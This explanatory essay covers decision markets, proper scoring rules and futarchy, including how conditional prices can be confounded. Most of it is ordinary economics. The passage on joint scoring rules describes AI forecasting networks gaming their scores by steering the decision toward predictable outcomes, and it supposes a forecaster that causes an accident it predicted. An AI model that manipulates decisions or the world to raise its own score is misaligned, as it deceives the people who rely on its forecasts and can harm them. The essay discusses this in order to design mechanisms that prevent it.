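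Even if the sponsor is insured, traders have to make bets 1,000 times larger than usual and leave the money there until the draw. Several commenters doubt that anyone would do this when government bonds pay about 5%. Another worries that people could distort the prices cheaply, since they would almost always get their money back. The reply is that larger subsidies attract larger bets against manipulators, so a manipulator's expected loss is the same as in a normal market. That is correct on average, but it depends on honest traders putting up very large sums for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a profit. A firm seeking a government contract can benefit from distorted prices in the other 999 cases.

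One commenter proposed avoiding the need for the insurer by running 1,000 markets on different questions and announcing that one, chosen at random, will count and the rest will be void. The sponsor then makes exactly one large payment. Traders can use the same money to back bets in all 1,000 markets, because they can lose it in only one. Dynomight suggested something similar in 2022: collect a hundred proposals for randomized trials, carry out a random 5% of them, pay the people who predicted those results, and use the predictions for the rest.

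Pooling is the most promising way to make randomizing affordable for an organization that has enough decisions to pool. A foundation awarding hundreds of small grants could do it, if an exchange accepted one deposit for many bets and the foundation were willing to leave any one of the grants to chance. Pooling is less attractive to a specialist who understands only one of the questions, since she still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid. It offers little to a government with a single large decision, which has no similar decisions to spread the risk over.

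No version of the scheme works for choices that someone else makes. A commenter who wanted to know what would happen if Apple sued him could not make Apple decide at random whether to sue. Nor can anyone randomize whether they succeed at something difficult, only whether they attempt it.

### Where randomizing is cheap

Choosing at random does the least harm when somebody makes the same small decision many thousands of times, such as which advertisement to show. Programs that learn from their results often already try apparently worse options now and then, because otherwise they might never discover a mistake. Wang and Pfeiffer trained their urn-guessing programs under such a rule. The decision-maker took the urn with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, and divided each score by the probability of the choice made.

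Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 programs, each seeing one ball, became about as accurate as one program that saw all the balls. Unlike the groups, the single program needed longer training as the number of balls rose. The urn choices were still worse than those an ideal calculation from the same balls would have produced, which Wang and Pfeiffer attribute to the random 10%. So the division by chance works as a training signal for self-interested programs. But these programs could practice repeatedly on the same two kinds of urn, and a bad draw harmed nobody.

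### Forecasting something that doesn't depend on the choice

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the random choice by asking the experts to forecast evidence the decision maker already has instead. Suppose a manager has to choose between two new products and has her own evidence about one of them, such as a test customer's reaction, which points the right way two times out of three. Each expert has an independent piece of evidence of the same quality. The manager keeps hers secret and asks the experts to forecast it.

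An expert who starts from even odds and whose own test customer liked the product gives it a 2/3 chance of success, and therefore a 5/9 chance that the manager's customer liked it too. The manager scores this forecast against her secret evidence, which is the same whichever product she launches. The experts therefore can't gain by influencing her choice, so she can always launch the product that looks better. She identifies that product by working back from their forecasts to the chances of success and adding what she knows herself.

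The incentive is weaker than it would be for a forecast of success. Under the quadratic rule, moving the forecast from 1/2 to 5/9 earns the expert a ninth of what moving it to 2/3 would earn, though the manager can raise the stakes to compensate. The manager must also report her own evidence truthfully and keep it from leaking. If she has none, she can get some from an adviser who receives a share of the profits, or from two experts whom she scores against each other. None of them may collude with the forecasters.

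In a simulation with three forecasting programs, the manager's choices eventually became as good as those based on an ideal calculation from all the evidence. The forecasts took about five million rounds to settle. Wang and Pfeiffer leave trials with people to later work.

The method pays experts only for knowledge that helps predict the manager's evidence. An engineer who has found a defect that no test customer would notice earns nothing by reporting it. For a new policy, it may also be hard to find evidence whose relation to success is known. In the simulation, the manager was a program that learned this relation from the results of its own choices, which it made partly at random while it was learning.

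## What can be learned from experts if the best-looking policy is always chosen?

Few governments would adopt a policy they believed to be worse just to encourage honest forecasts. But if a government always adopts the policy that looks best, no payment rule can guarantee that an expert expects to earn more by giving her honest forecasts for every policy than by giving any other answer. The government can instead ask her only which policy to adopt, and pay her according to how that policy turns out.

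### Paying for a recommendation

Chen and colleagues suggest that the energy company offer one expert a percentage of its profit and ask her what to build. Suppose either project would earn $1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and her share is 1%. If she thinks wind has a 2/5 chance of success and solar has a 1/3 chance, she expects $4,000 from recommending wind and about $3,300 from recommending solar, so she recommends wind. The company can follow her advice every time, because she gains nothing by misleading it about solar.

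The method also works for goals other than profit. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable payment exists exactly when a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences, so she never values a mixture of two prospects above the better of them. Anyone who maximizes expected utility meets this condition, even if she dislikes risk. A minister violates it if he would rather toss a coin to decide which of two towns gets a new hospital than give it to either town outright. An expert's expected pay is a convex function of her beliefs, so she can never expect to earn more by advising the coin toss than by advising the better-paid of the two choices.

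### Why the forecast shrinks to one number

The company would probably also like to know what to expect from the project it builds. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that the company can reward an expert for an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of the recommended project's expected value, but not for honest reports of anything else about that project.

Paying the expert for the full forecast by the quadratic rule would again reward them for recommending the policy whose outcome is easiest to predict, even if that policy is certain to fail. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail when forecasts influence outcomes, even if the forecasts are conditional on whatever carries that influence.

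Using a different scoring formula doesn't help. Suppose that option A earns $4 million for certain and option B is equally likely to earn nothing or $8 million. A company that cares only about expected profit is indifferent between them. If the expert were paid more on average for an honest forecast of A than for an honest forecast of B, that would still be true if B became very slightly better, and the expert would then recommend the wrong option. To prevent this, the average payment must be the same for both forecasts.

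Option C is a coin toss between A and B. It also earns $4 million on average, so an honest forecast of C must have the same expected pay as an honest forecast of A or B. The expected pay for forecasting C when C is true is the average of what that forecast would earn if A were true and if B were true. Neither can exceed the expected pay for an honest forecast, so both must equal it. An expert who knows that the company will earn exactly $4 million can therefore report a 25% chance of earning nothing without reducing her expected pay.

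The problem does not arise when the only outcomes are success and failure, because the expected value then determines the probability. That is why Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule could elicit an honest probability for the best option.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. For example, suppose each share pays $1 for every million dollars of profit, and the price starts at zero and rises by a cent with each share sold. An expert who recommends wind and expects it to earn $4 million will buy until the price reaches $4. She pays $800 for 400 shares and expects to get $1,600 back. The company can infer her estimate from the price at which she stops. If she expects solar to earn $3 million, she would buy only 300 shares after recommending it and expect to gain $450 instead of $800,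 so she prefers to recommend wind.

The shares have to pay out on everything the decision maker cares about. If the company cares more about avoiding bankruptcy than its profit figures show, the payout must reflect that. A government has no profit to share, so it would have to put a value on the result of its policy by the time it pays the expert.

When there are several experts, none can be allowed to sell shares short, that is, to profit if the project goes badly. A trader who lowers a price in a decision market is selling short in this sense. Because of this ban, the company can no longer pay experts according to how much they change its mind. In a prediction market, a trader who agrees with the price earns nothing, whereas under a strictly proper rule of Oesterheld and Conitzer's kind, even an expert whose information is useless to the company expects to be paid. The company could instead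 set each expert's share by how valuable her information is likely to be, but it would have to judge that value in advance.

### Experts who care which policy wins

An expert may have personal reasons to favor a policy. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor choosing between the park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, and he gets a small kickback if she hires the hall.

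Suppose she hires the hall if he reports 40% or more, and pays him by the quadratic rule, multiplied by $100. If he believes there is a 30% chance of rain, he expects $58 for reporting 30% and $56 for reporting 40%. A $10 kickback more than covers the $2 difference. With that kickback, he will exaggerate whenever he believes the chance is between about 18% and 40%.

Boutilier's remedy, called a compensation rule, subtracts the expert's private benefit from her score. The mayor pays the forecaster $10 less whenever she hires the hall, which cancels the kickback and leaves the forecaster with the quadratic score. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for an interested expert is an ordinary proper score minus the benefit she gets from the decision. The mayor can keep her 40% threshold secret if the forecaster trusts her to make the right deduction.

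But the deduction may make the forecaster unwilling to take part. If the kickback were $1,000, he would owe the mayor money whenever she hired the hall, and he might prefer to say nothing and hope that she hires it anyway. To be sure of getting his forecast, she would have to leave him at least as well off as his favorite decision would, which could cost her as much as the kickback. Boutilier therefore recommends using experts who have little stake in the decision or share the decision maker's interests, or employees who can't refuse to give a forecast.

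The mayor also has to know how large the kickback is. If it is actually $12 and she deducts $10, the forecaster still gains $2 by getting the hall hired, so he will exaggerate when he believes the chance of rain is between 30% and 40%. This does limited harm, because those are the cases where the choice between the park and the hall matters least to her. An industry facing a new regulation may have millions at stake and good reason to hide how much, so it would be harder to estimate its stake and to make a payment that offsets it.

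Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect what the expert predicts. The mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect whether it rains, so she can score every forecast. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a way to score recommendations under a similar assumption. If an adviser recommends the park and the mayor chooses the hall, she can still use the weather to work out what the advice would have been worth. Interest rates, however, do affect unemployment. A central bank could subtract an expert's known private benefit from the payout on her shares, and the two would cancel as before, but the bank still wouldn't learn from the deduction alone what unemployment would have been under the rate it didn't choose.

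Some experts can change the outcome themselves. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release may encourage sabotage. They work out which proper scoring rules never reward harmful acts, and find that the extra cost of using them grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of experts. An ordinary market costs less because it pays only for improvements on the last forecast, but this also lets a trader who has bet against the product profit from its failure.

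### Setting forecasters against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a way to remove a forecaster's incentive to steer a decision without putting a value on outcomes. In one example, a hospital is deciding whether to give extra care to a type of patient. The care would cut their death rate from 90% to 20%. A single forecaster paid by the quadratic rule expects 0.68 if she is honest and the hospital gives the care. If she claims that more than 90% would die with the care, the hospital withholds it, and her accurate forecast of 90% without it earns an expected 0.82. She earns more by lying because the outcome is more predictable without the care.

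Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters for both numbers. Each is paid her score on the chosen option minus the other forecasters' average score on it, so the payments always add up to zero. For each option, the hospital goes by the most favorable forecast anyone gave, then chooses the option that looks best.

Suppose one forecaster claims that 95% die with the care, and the other gives the true figure, 20%. The hospital believes the 20% and gives the care, and the liar expects to lose 2 × 0.75² = 1.125 to her rival. If both claim 95%, either can expect to win that amount by switching to the truth. They can't sustain a lie that makes withholding care look safe either. If both claim that only 10% die without it, either can switch to the true 90% and expect to win 1.28, because the hospital will still believe the other's 10% and withhold care.

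Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no forecaster can do better by changing only their own), the decision maker takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth. Each forecaster does strictly worse by misreporting on that option, so the decision maker gets the full forecast for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that she can't get this from a single expert. Hudson also proves that among symmetric rules, only this kind of relative payment works.

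A decision market also pays relative scores, but it measures them against an earlier price, which may be wrong. A forecaster can exploit an error in that price, but she has no such error to exploit when her rival knows as much as she does. The theorem depends on this, since it assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

Suppose instead that both forecasters report honestly, but one believes solar has a 2/3 chance of success while the other knows that the chance is 1/3. They agree on 2/5 for wind. The company believes the optimist and builds solar, the worse project, and the better-informed forecaster expects to collect 2/9 from her rival. If the company averaged their forecasts, it would still choose solar, at 1/2, over wind. One of the main reasons for running a market is to combine what experts know, and here the company has failed to do that.

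Hudson considers the assumption less worrying when both forecasters are copies of one AI model. He tested the method on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. The training rewarded any influence on the decision that raised their scores. Networks scored only on their own accuracy became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions fell after improving at first, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With relative scores, accuracy rose for both the chosen actions and the full set, and the decision maker's results continued to improve. However, the simulated decision maker chose partly at random, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about one who always takes the best-looking option.

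A reader of *Safe Predictive Agents With Joint Scoring Rules*, a LessWrong post about the method, asked whether competing forecasters might try to make the world harder to predict. The reply was that this would hurt them all equally, so none would gain. That holds for any influence they have through their forecasts. But a forecaster who could also act in other ways might gain by predicting an accident that her rivals thought unlikely and then causing it.

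### Which outcomes to ask about

Before anyone can forecast, somebody has to decide which outcomes the forecasts should distinguish. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, use competition to settle this as well. In their example, a company is choosing between its old software and a new version:

| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
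| Value to the company | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Chance with old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance with new software | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% |

On these numbers, the old software is worth 7.60 on average and the new software 7.45. But if an expert reports only the chances of success and failure, and the company values each of these outcomes at the midpoint of its two versions, the new software looks better, at 7.75 against 7.40. The expert's summary is accurate, but it leaves out the new software's high risk of a major failure.

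Hudson and colleagues prove that, in general, no way of paying a single expert can ensure that she reports the simplest set of outcomes that leaves out nothing relevant. It can be done with two experts, where the first proposes a set and the second may split some of its outcomes into more detailed ones. The first earns more for a simpler set, but she pays the second a large penalty if the split changes the company's decision. She therefore does best by proposing the simplest set for which no further split would change the decision.

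They tried the idea on language models that chose software tests to help a weaker model pick the better of two programs. When just asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 supplied nearly 14 on average. When prompted to act as if it were paid under the scheme, it supplied fewer tests, and the weaker model chose correctly more often than with ordinary prompts. The competing experts are again assumed to have the same information. Checking code is also much easier than forecasting a policy, because anyone can run the tests.

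### What remains unknown about the rejected options

An expert who owns shares in the recommended project has no reason to lie about the others, but also no reason to study them beyond checking that they are worse. If turbines become more expensive after she recommends wind, the company can't rely on any figure she gave for solar and will have to ask her again.

Competition between forecasters partly deters misreporting about rejected options. Suppose two forecasters know that wind has a 2/5 chance of success and solar 1/3, and one reports that solar has no chance. Her rival can rate solar just above 2/5, get it built and expect to win about 0.21 from her. Under the quadratic rule, this threat limits the error on a rejected option to the gap between its true chance and the best option's, which here is about seven percentage points. But if an option has a 10% chance and the best has 80%, a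 forecaster can safely report anything up to 80% for the weaker one. The forecasts are therefore most reliable for options that are nearly as good as the best one. Even the order of the rejected options can be wrong, since if the best option has a 40% chance, forecasters could rank a 20% option above a 30% one without risk.

Hudson describes a decision rule that makes honesty strictly best for every option by always choosing one on which the forecasters disagree. But under this rule, even the slightest disagreement could lead the company to choose a bad option. A more practical compromise is to choose at random only among options that the decision maker would accept anyway. If competing forecasters share the same knowledge, this is enough to get honest forecasts for all of those options. It also avoids the requirement under full support that even a disastrous policy have some chance of being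 chosen.

A government that refuses even this much randomness can still get experts to say honestly which policy they think is best, and perhaps to forecast honestly what that policy will bring. It can't get a reliable estimate of how much better that policy is than the alternatives, because that requires a forecast for a policy it rejected.

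## Do conditional market prices show what a policy would cause?

Even if every trader is honest, the prices in a pair of conditional markets can make a useful policy look harmful. Suppose an epidemic is about to reach a city and is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mask mandate, a severe epidemic would kill 100 people and a mild one 20. A mandate would cut deaths by a fifth in either case. The health department will learn the severity before it decides, and it imposes mandates in 90% of severe epidemics and 10% of mild ones.

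Traders know all of this except the severity. They can buy a contract that pays $1 for every death if the city imposes a mandate, and another that pays $1 for every death if it doesn't. The operator refunds the bets on whichever option the city rejects. If the city does impose a mandate, there is a 90% chance that the epidemic is severe, so the fair prices are:

- with a mandate: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 16 = 73.6
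- without a mandate: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28

A city that always imposed a mandate would have 48 deaths on average, and a city that never did would have 60, so the mandate saves 12 lives on average. A reader who took the gap between the prices for the mandate's effect would wrongly conclude that it kills about 46 people. The traders are still right to price the first contract above $48, because anyone who sold it at $48 would lose $25.60 on average whenever the city imposed a mandate.

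This can happen even if the department doesn't react strongly to severity. Suppose it imposes mandates in a fraction *a* of severe epidemics and 1 − *a* of mild ones. The price with a mandate is then 16 + 64*a*, and the price without one is 100 − 80*a*. These are equal when *a* is 7/12, so the mandate looks harmful if the department uses it in more than about 58% of severe epidemics and fewer than about 42% of mild ones.

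Severity is a confounder here because it influences both the choice and the outcome. A conditional price equals the causal estimate if, when they trade, traders know everything that influences the choice and is also related to the outcome. If traders knew the severity, the prices would be 80 and 100 in a severe epidemic or 16 and 20 in a mild one, and both pairs would correctly show the benefit. If traders didn't know the severity but the department chose by tossing a coin, the prices would be 48 and 60. A mayor's dislike of masks could also influence the choice without distorting the prices, as long as it had no other connection with the number of deaths.

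Statisticians write the first kind of estimate as P(outcome | policy) and the second as P(outcome | do(policy)), where "do" means that somebody sets the policy regardless of what would otherwise have determined it.

### How the objection developed

Hanson says in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) that he discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, in a talk in October 1999. His post *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with a board that knows more than the market about whether to fire a chief executive. In a simplified version, there is a 60% chance that the company's shares would be worth $60 if the board fires him and $50 if it keeps him, and a 40% chance that they would be worth $90 if it fires him and $100 if it keeps him. Firing him is slightly better on average, at $72 against $70. But the board knows which case it is in, so it fires him in the first and keeps him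 in the second. The conditional prices are therefore $60 for firing him and $100 for keeping him, which makes keeping him look much better.

Hanson designed his example as a worst case. He also drew the same diagram for many other relationships between the two share values, found that the bias seldom changed which option looked better, and concluded that the problem is rare. But the diagrams don't show how often each relationship occurs in real decisions. Governments tend to act more forcefully when things are going badly, and in the epidemic example even a mild tendency to do so reverses which option looks better.

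*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders Huitfeldt, 2015) gave an early general statement of the objection. Huitfeldt imagines an American presidential election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, with a market on whether North Korea will then launch a nuclear attack on the United States. There are seven equally likely states of the world. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them and attacks in two of those, whoever is president. Each candidate wins two of these four states, one with an attack and one without. In the other three states, rebels overthrow Kim and there is no attack. Clinton wins one of these and Bush wins two.

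Clinton therefore wins in three states and Bush in four, and an attack occurs in one of Clinton's states and one of Bush's. The conditional probability of an attack is 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, although the true risk is 2/7 under either president. The prices make Bush look safer even though everyone in the story knows that the choice makes no difference. Huitfeldt thought a binding promise to let the market alone choose the president would definitely solve this in theory.

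*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives a possible example, from a play-money market, of conditional prices that differ partly for reasons other than the policy's effect. The market put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and prices in related markets implied 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation, that NATO and Russian planes would clash, is probably right. But a declaration could also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other dangerous steps. We can't tell from the two prices how much of the gap comes from each.

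Sometimes the outcome causes the policy. A treaty to cut emissions might do nothing, but voters might demand it once emissions had risen. Sponsors can rule this out by asking about a decision next month and an outcome two years later, but that doesn't remove confounders. In one of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire who has bought a company may hate its chief executive enough to fire him and then wreck the company out of spite. Traders should therefore expect the share price to fall if the chief executive is fired, even if he was bad at the job.

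The confounder can even be the size of the policy's own effect. In *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* (2024), the LessWrong writer philh imagines a clothing bill that would raise the chance of high sales of Crocs shoes from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study and will sign the bill only if it shows the larger effect. The market price conditional on signing is then 10%, but before the study, the best estimate of the chance of high sales if the president were to sign the bill is 9%.

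Several of these writers say that conditional markets follow evidential decision theory rather than causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it brings about. Philosophers usually need strange cases to separate the two theories. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor has already put a million dollars in a box, or left it empty, according to its forecast of what you will choose. But a commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* points out that evidential and causal markets disagree about everyday decisions. This is because a person making a choice normally knows her own evidence, so she learns nothing new about the world from the choice itself. A trader doesn't know what the decision maker will find out, so he can learn something about the world from what she chooses.

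### A worse coin at a higher price

Huitfeldt's cure would remove the health department's judgment, NATO's temper and the spiteful billionaire, because prices alone would decide. In June 2025, Dynomight argued that this still isn't enough, using a thought experiment with two coins. Bolton Bailey, who also made the case for joint markets, then ran it on Manifold. Hanson quotes the rules:

- Coin A is biased, with a 60% chance of heads on any flip.
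- Coin B comes up the same way on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads.
- Twenty-four hours before the markets close, everyone learns which kind of coin B is.
- When the markets close, the operator flips the coin with the higher price. Its contracts pay $1 for heads and nothing for tails, and the operator refunds all the bets on the other coin.

Before the announcement, A is the better coin to flip by one percentage point. Traders nevertheless pushed the price of B to about $0.90, according to Manifold's newsletter (*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, 2025). Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins, hoping to close the gap, but it stayed large.

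A refund is worth more for B than for A. Suppose a trader buys a B contract at price p. If B is the heads coin, its price will rise after the announcement, the operator will flip it, and she will receive $1. If B is the tails coin, its price will probably fall below A's, and she will get her money back. Let c be the chance of a refund if B is the tails coin. She breaks even when

p = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × c × p,

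which gives

p = 0.59/(1 − 0.41c).

| Chance of a refund if B is the tails coin | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.59 |
| 4% | $0.60 |
| 50% | $0.74 |
| 84% | $0.90 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

A price of $0.90 thus implies that traders saw an 84% chance of a refund and a 16% chance that B would stay on top even after everyone knew it was worthless. Hanson's version of the calculation assumes that the wrong coin wins equally often whether B is good or bad, which gives an error rate of about 14% at the same price. Both calculations treat play money like real money and ignore the cost of tying it up.

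The same formula gives the probability of heads if the operator ends up flipping B, so $0.90 was a reasonable conditional forecast. But it overstated the chance of heads for anyone who flipped B immediately because of the price, which was 59%.

The market closed after the announcement, so under its rule B was flipped if it was good and A otherwise. This gives an 83.6% chance of heads, which is higher than for either coin alone. Dynomight accepted that the prices were right by the time the market closed, and therefore proposed a variant in which the closing date is uncertain. Each day, the operator draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once. If it is 2, the operator reveals what B is. Otherwise, nothing happens.

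The market is now equally likely to close before or after the revelation. If B is the tails coin, traders have a 50% chance of learning this in time to get a refund, so B's break-even price is $0.74. That is above A's $0.60 on every day before the revelation. If the market closes first, the operator flips B, the worse coin, because its price was higher. So a promise to obey the market doesn't guarantee a good choice, contrary to what Huitfeldt expected.

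### Is the example contrived?

Hanson agrees that the prices are badly biased in both versions and should not be taken at face value. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price and then affects the decision. He again advises deciding at an announced moment, so that nobody expects to learn more between the last trade and the decision, and adds that sponsors should let people with inside information trade.

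For a decision that could come at any time, he proposes a separate market just before each possible moment, with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the options. A bet on flipping B today then stands only if the operator flips B based on what people know today, so its price should be about $0.59. If the operator can wait for the revelation, waiting should be worth up to $0.84. This solves the coin problem, but a government that might act on any day of the year would need a new set of markets every day. Traders would get refunds on nearly all their bets on acting, so they would have little reason to study any one day's question.

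Manifold's newsletter also accepts the result, but compares it to gerrymandering. If 60% of voters support one party, someone can still draw ten districts so that the other party wins six. People conclude that representative government needs protection against this abuse, not that it is fundamentally flawed. The newsletter considers the coin market equally artificial, because traders know the exact odds, that the truth about one option will come out before the decision, and that the market price will determine the choice.

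The exact odds don't matter much. With the same 84% chance of a refund, B would have a higher price than A even if B had only a 20% chance of being the heads coin. Information also often arrives before a decision. Boards wait for audits and ministries wait for the latest figures, and there is often much more left to learn about some options than others. The epidemic example produces a larger error without the last feature. The newsletter is right that a careful sponsor can reduce the problem, but a sponsor who does nothing should expect some bias, usually in favor of whichever option would be abandoned if bad news arrived.

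### Can traders create the confounder themselves?

Hanson's reply implies that the bias disappears once prices contain all the relevant information. In January 2026, one critic denied this and called futarchy "parasitic" on the organization it governs. He imagines a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Everyone knows it would waste money, but traders might believe that a market approves monuments only when the economy is strong.

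Suppose, for illustration, that national welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and that the statue lowers it by 1. If the market approves such statues in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times, the price is 79 with the statue and 70 without it, so the market approves it. By the same reasoning, the market might reject a useful bailout because traders take approval as a sign of a coming crisis.

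The critic argues that such a belief can sustain itself. Someone with good news about the economy would normally have to buy both contracts and get a refund on one. If everybody expects good times to bring approval, she can put all her money into the approval contract, which raises its price and makes the belief come true. Traders then profit from what they know about the economy, and the public pays for the statue. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium.

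He assumes in his equations that approval is linked to good times, but a trader can profit by breaking that link. Suppose good news has pushed the price with the statue up to 99, while the price without it is still 70. A trader can infer that times are good and that welfare without the statue would be 100. She can buy the second contract until its price is just above 99. The market then rejects the statue, her bets stand, and she gains about 15 per contract. If other traders outbid her, she gets a refund. The same incentive rewarded the energy expert for misreporting, but here it leads to the better choice.

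A trader who wants to correct a distorted price needs enough money to move it and enough confidence in what the first price reveals. When information is sparse and scattered, nobody may have both, and a shared belief could then distort a market for some time. The critic's argument shows that this is possible, but not that it would be the normal result even with rational traders, as he claims. His case is stronger when officials can override the prices, because their reasons are then an ordinary confounder.

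### Settling bets only after a random choice

Random choice removes confounding for the same reason that it works in medical trials: a coin toss has nothing to do with how sick the patient is. It matters a great deal which bets the operator then settles. In the epidemic example, the possible arrangements give these prices:

| Arrangement | With a mandate | Without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The department decides, and all bets on its choice stand | 73.6 | 28.0 |
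| A coin toss replaces 5% of decisions, and all bets on the choice stand | 72.3 | 29.6 |
| A coin toss replaces 5% of decisions, and bets stand only in those cases | 48.0 | 60.0 |

Adding a few random decisions to the ordinary ones hardly helps, because traders still take a mandate as a sign that the epidemic is probably severe. The city would have to toss a coin for about 79% of its decisions before the mandate looked beneficial. If bets count only when a coin toss made the decision, the prices are right even when coin tosses are rare.

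When people and institutions sometimes act unpredictably in the ordinary course of business, market prices reflect a little of the causal effect but keep most of the bias, as in the second row of the table. For example, if Apple's chief executive might keep a terrible designer whatever investors think, the share price should fall at least a little when he hires one. This is not enough to make the necessary correction in real markets, although *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* claims that it is. The post's formal scheme, which voids every bet unless a random draw makes the decision, is like the third row and does work.

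Hanson would prefer to randomize only rejections. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, because dropping a good reform usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. If all bets stand, whether or not the decision was random, this raises the price without a mandate only from 28 to 31. A reader of the post asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random, and in this example it probably would. If the market without a mandate counted only epidemics in which the city had planned a mandate and then dropped it by lot, 90% of them would be severe, and the price would be 92. The price with a mandate is 73.6, which is exactly the one-fifth reduction. This comparison applies only to epidemics in which the city wanted a mandate, but that may be all a city considering one needs.

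The department could also keep most of its discretion by using a lottery with stated odds. Suppose it drew lots with a 90% chance of a mandate in a severe epidemic and a 10% chance in a mild one. If the operator divided each payment by the probability of the choice the department made, the prices would again be 48 and 60. The department would have to draw lots and reveal the odds afterwards, so the habit described at the start of the example would not be enough.

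The 2026 critic objects that traders would still consider how officials use the prices. In most cases they would have no reason to, since their bets count only when a random draw makes the decision. His more serious objection concerns manipulation. Suppose a random draw awards a contract 1% of the time, and officials otherwise give it to the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor could risk up to 158 times the contract's value to inflate its own price and still break even on average, because it would lose the money only one time in 200. Honest traders would need similar sums to oppose it. They might back their bets with tickets that pay $1 only if the random draw makes their bets count. These should cost about half a cent each, but somebody would have to sell enough of them.

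Nobody will choose a president at random, so Hanson has suggested settling election markets only when the vote is nearly tied and the winner is almost a matter of chance. Dynomight likes the idea but notes that a close result can have its own effects. If one candidate would dispute a narrow defeat and cause riots, the market will make her opponent look dangerous, even though he would govern well after a clear win. Choosing a policy by lottery can also change its effects. People might not comply with a mask mandate they know was decided by a coin toss as they would with one that doctors had asked for.

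### Letting the market's own advice decide

If the city promised to follow the prices and no trader could learn the severity before the close, the choice would carry no information about severity, and the prices would be 48 and 60. To keep the promise, the department would have to ignore what it knows. That does no harm in this example, because a mandate helps in both kinds of epidemic. If a mandate did more harm than good in mild epidemics, the city would be giving up useful information.

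The prices can still mislead while trading continues and traders know different things. Dynomight's 2022 post describes a blogger who considers an appeal from a banned commenter only if the market price puts its chance of success above 25%. Suppose the price is 30% and a trader believes that 20% is right. If she is correct, others will probably come to agree, the price will drop below 25%, and she will get a refund instead of a profit. If she is wrong, her bet will stand and she will lose. So she doesn't bet, and the price remains too high.

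A trader whose own purchase puts an option in first place has no such protection, because she can't assume that someone else has found out the option is good. The bias should therefore shrink as the close approaches and there is less left to learn. The last prices are the best ones to use, but they are also the easiest for a last trader to manipulate, as in Othman and Sandholm's example. If the sponsor hides the closing time to stop her, traders are again uncertain about timing, which is what raised the price of coin B to $0.74.

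### Publishing what the decision maker knows

The department could instead publish its data before trading begins, or let its staff trade. If traders learned the severity this way, the prices would be correct, and the department could keep full control of the decision. Hanson has recommended this since at least his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*.

Partial disclosure helps much less. Suppose the published data leave traders 80% sure that the epidemic is severe, while the department knows for certain. The true averages are 67.2 deaths with a mandate and 84 without, but the prices would be 78.3 and 44.6, so the mandate would still look harmful. Traders would have to be more than 96% sure that the epidemic is severe before the prices put the options in the right order. Even a small amount of undisclosed information matters, because a decision against a mandate would be strong evidence that the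 epidemic was mild.

Some of what drives a decision can't be published. NATO can release intelligence about Russian forces, but not a reliable measure of its own leaders' nerve. A government may also have good reasons to keep its evidence secret, and officials who trade on that evidence could have other reasons to want the price higher or lower.

### Measuring the confounders

If the decision maker won't disclose the severity in advance but everyone will know it later, the sponsor can open four markets, one for each combination of severity and policy. Their prices would be 80 and 100 for a severe epidemic and 16 and 20 for a mild one. The two severities are equally likely, so averaging their prices for each policy gives 48 and 60 again. In Huitfeldt's election, the same method gives a 50% risk under either president if Kim stays in power and none if he falls. The weighted average is 2/7 for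 both presidents.

Huitfeldt nevertheless considers this impractical, because the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of confounders. Ten confounders with two values each would require 2,048 markets, and operators would void nearly all the bets. Even with a single confounder, a severe epidemic without a mandate happens only 5% of the time. A commenter on his post replies that the calculation can be much smaller when few variables affect one another, but adds that how to get the right quantities from a market is probably an open problem.

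Traders would also have to agree on what the confounders are, and expert opinion may change before the bets settle. Dynomight adds that the list has to include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision influences. If the city classified epidemics by how full its hospitals were a month later, a successful mandate could cause a severe epidemic to be classified as mild, and market prices would leave out part of the mandate's benefit. Observational studies have the same difficulty, which is why Dynomight recommends against this remedy.

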